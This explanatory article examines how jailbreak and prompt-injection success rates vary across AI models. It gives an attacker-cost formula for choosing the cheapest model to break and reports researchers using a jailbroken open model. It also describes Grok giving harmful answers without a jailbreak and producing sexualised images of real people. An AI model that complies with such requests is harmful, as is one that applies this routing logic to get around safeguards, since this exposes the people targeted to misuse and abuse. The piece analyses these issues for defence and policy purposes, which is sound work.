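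A model's settings can also change how often attacks succeed. Cisco tested 15 closed models and found that switching on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by about 45 percentage points. If "High" in the newer Grok's name refers to a reasoning setting, some of its improvement may come from that setting rather than from better safeguards.

Cisco's results also show how much single-message tests can miss. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2% of the time with one message and 11% over several turns. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 3% and 25%. Amazon's Nova models, however, resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-message ones, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

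The security company Gray Swan has since launched a tracker that covers 17 kinds of test. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant to instructions hidden in material it read. Within 15 attacks, such instructions succeeded 2.3% of the time against it and 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia. Google's older model had been the second weakest in FAR.AI's ranking, but the new model's resistance to hidden instructions doesn't show that it would refuse a user who asks for help with a weapon.

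### The cheapest model that can do the job

An attacker doesn't have to break the best-defended model. If several models can do the job, what matters is

attacker's cost = the lowest value of (cost to break + cost to use) among those models

Suppose all four models in FAR.AI's test cost the same to use and could help equally well with some attack. An attacker with FAR.AI's tools would choose Grok and pay about $58. If Anthropic made Claude ten times harder to break, the attacker would still pay $58. If Grok's developer matched Claude's defences, the attacker would switch to Gemini and pay $278. Stronger safeguards on the best-defended model help only when the attacker needs something that the other models can't do.

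*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* makes the same point, that an attacker refused by one model can move to the next. FAR.AI offers no data on how many attackers do this, and some may give up or attract attention while trying. But its own researchers switched to three open-weight models to rate the harmful requests for the test, because commercial models often refused. They also used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek's open V4-Pro model to write many of the requests and sample answers.

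Open models are the obvious alternative for attackers, who can remove the safeguards and can't be banned. These models are usually less capable than the best hosted ones, but the UK AI Security Institute found that recent Chinese ones matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If a closed model gains a new hacking ability, an open one may therefore have it four to seven months later, so even perfect safeguards on the closed model would give defenders only that long to prepare.

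One of those open models, GLM-5.2, scored within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on capability in the July ranking by F5 Labs (2026), but only 46.58 for security, compared with 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. Stronger security might have stopped people from misusing the model through someone else's service, but not those who run it themselves.

The lag applies to hacking tests and could be different for biology. Running a large open model also takes expensive chips, which the attacker has to buy or rent. A group that needs the best model can't switch to an open one, so it has to break the best model, wait for open models to catch up, or manage without it.

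The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a rating system for jailbreaks that takes these alternatives into account. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft scores jailbreaks from zero to three on each of four criteria: the ability an attacker gains, the range of tasks the jailbreak covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The first criterion matters most, and a jailbreak scores zero on it if the attacker could do the same with existing tools or a less guarded model.

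The same jailbreak could therefore get a lower rating in 2028 than in 2026, even if nobody has fixed it, because attackers' alternatives will have improved. Rating jailbreaks this way is sensible for deciding which fault to repair first. But if every company used the ratings to justify leaving a fault alone, each could point to another company's weak model, and attackers would still have weak models to use.

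### When nobody needs a jailbreak

Some attackers don't need to break a system's safeguards, because it gives them what they want when they ask. FAR.AI put each of its 180 technical requests to several models ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once for 15 of the requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro for one each, and Claude Fable 5 for none. On another 180 requests with more obvious harmful intent, no model gave a harmful answer.

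The Grok image editor was far more open in January 2026. At the rate Reuters journalists first measured, a person needed an average of 1.2 requests to turn a photo of a clothed person into a sexualised picture. After X announced restrictions, the average was 1.5, a difference that someone who wanted to humiliate an acquaintance would hardly have noticed.

Rival chatbots declined similar requests, so companies could already prevent at least the most obvious form of this abuse. But those refusals did little to protect the people in the photographs while anyone could use Grok instead. Protecting them required every popular tool to refuse, including tools from companies that saw no commercial reason to block such requests.

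An EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material applies from 2 December 2026. It may give companies a reason to block requests that their systems can already recognise, but it will be much harder to enforce against someone who runs an open image generator at home.
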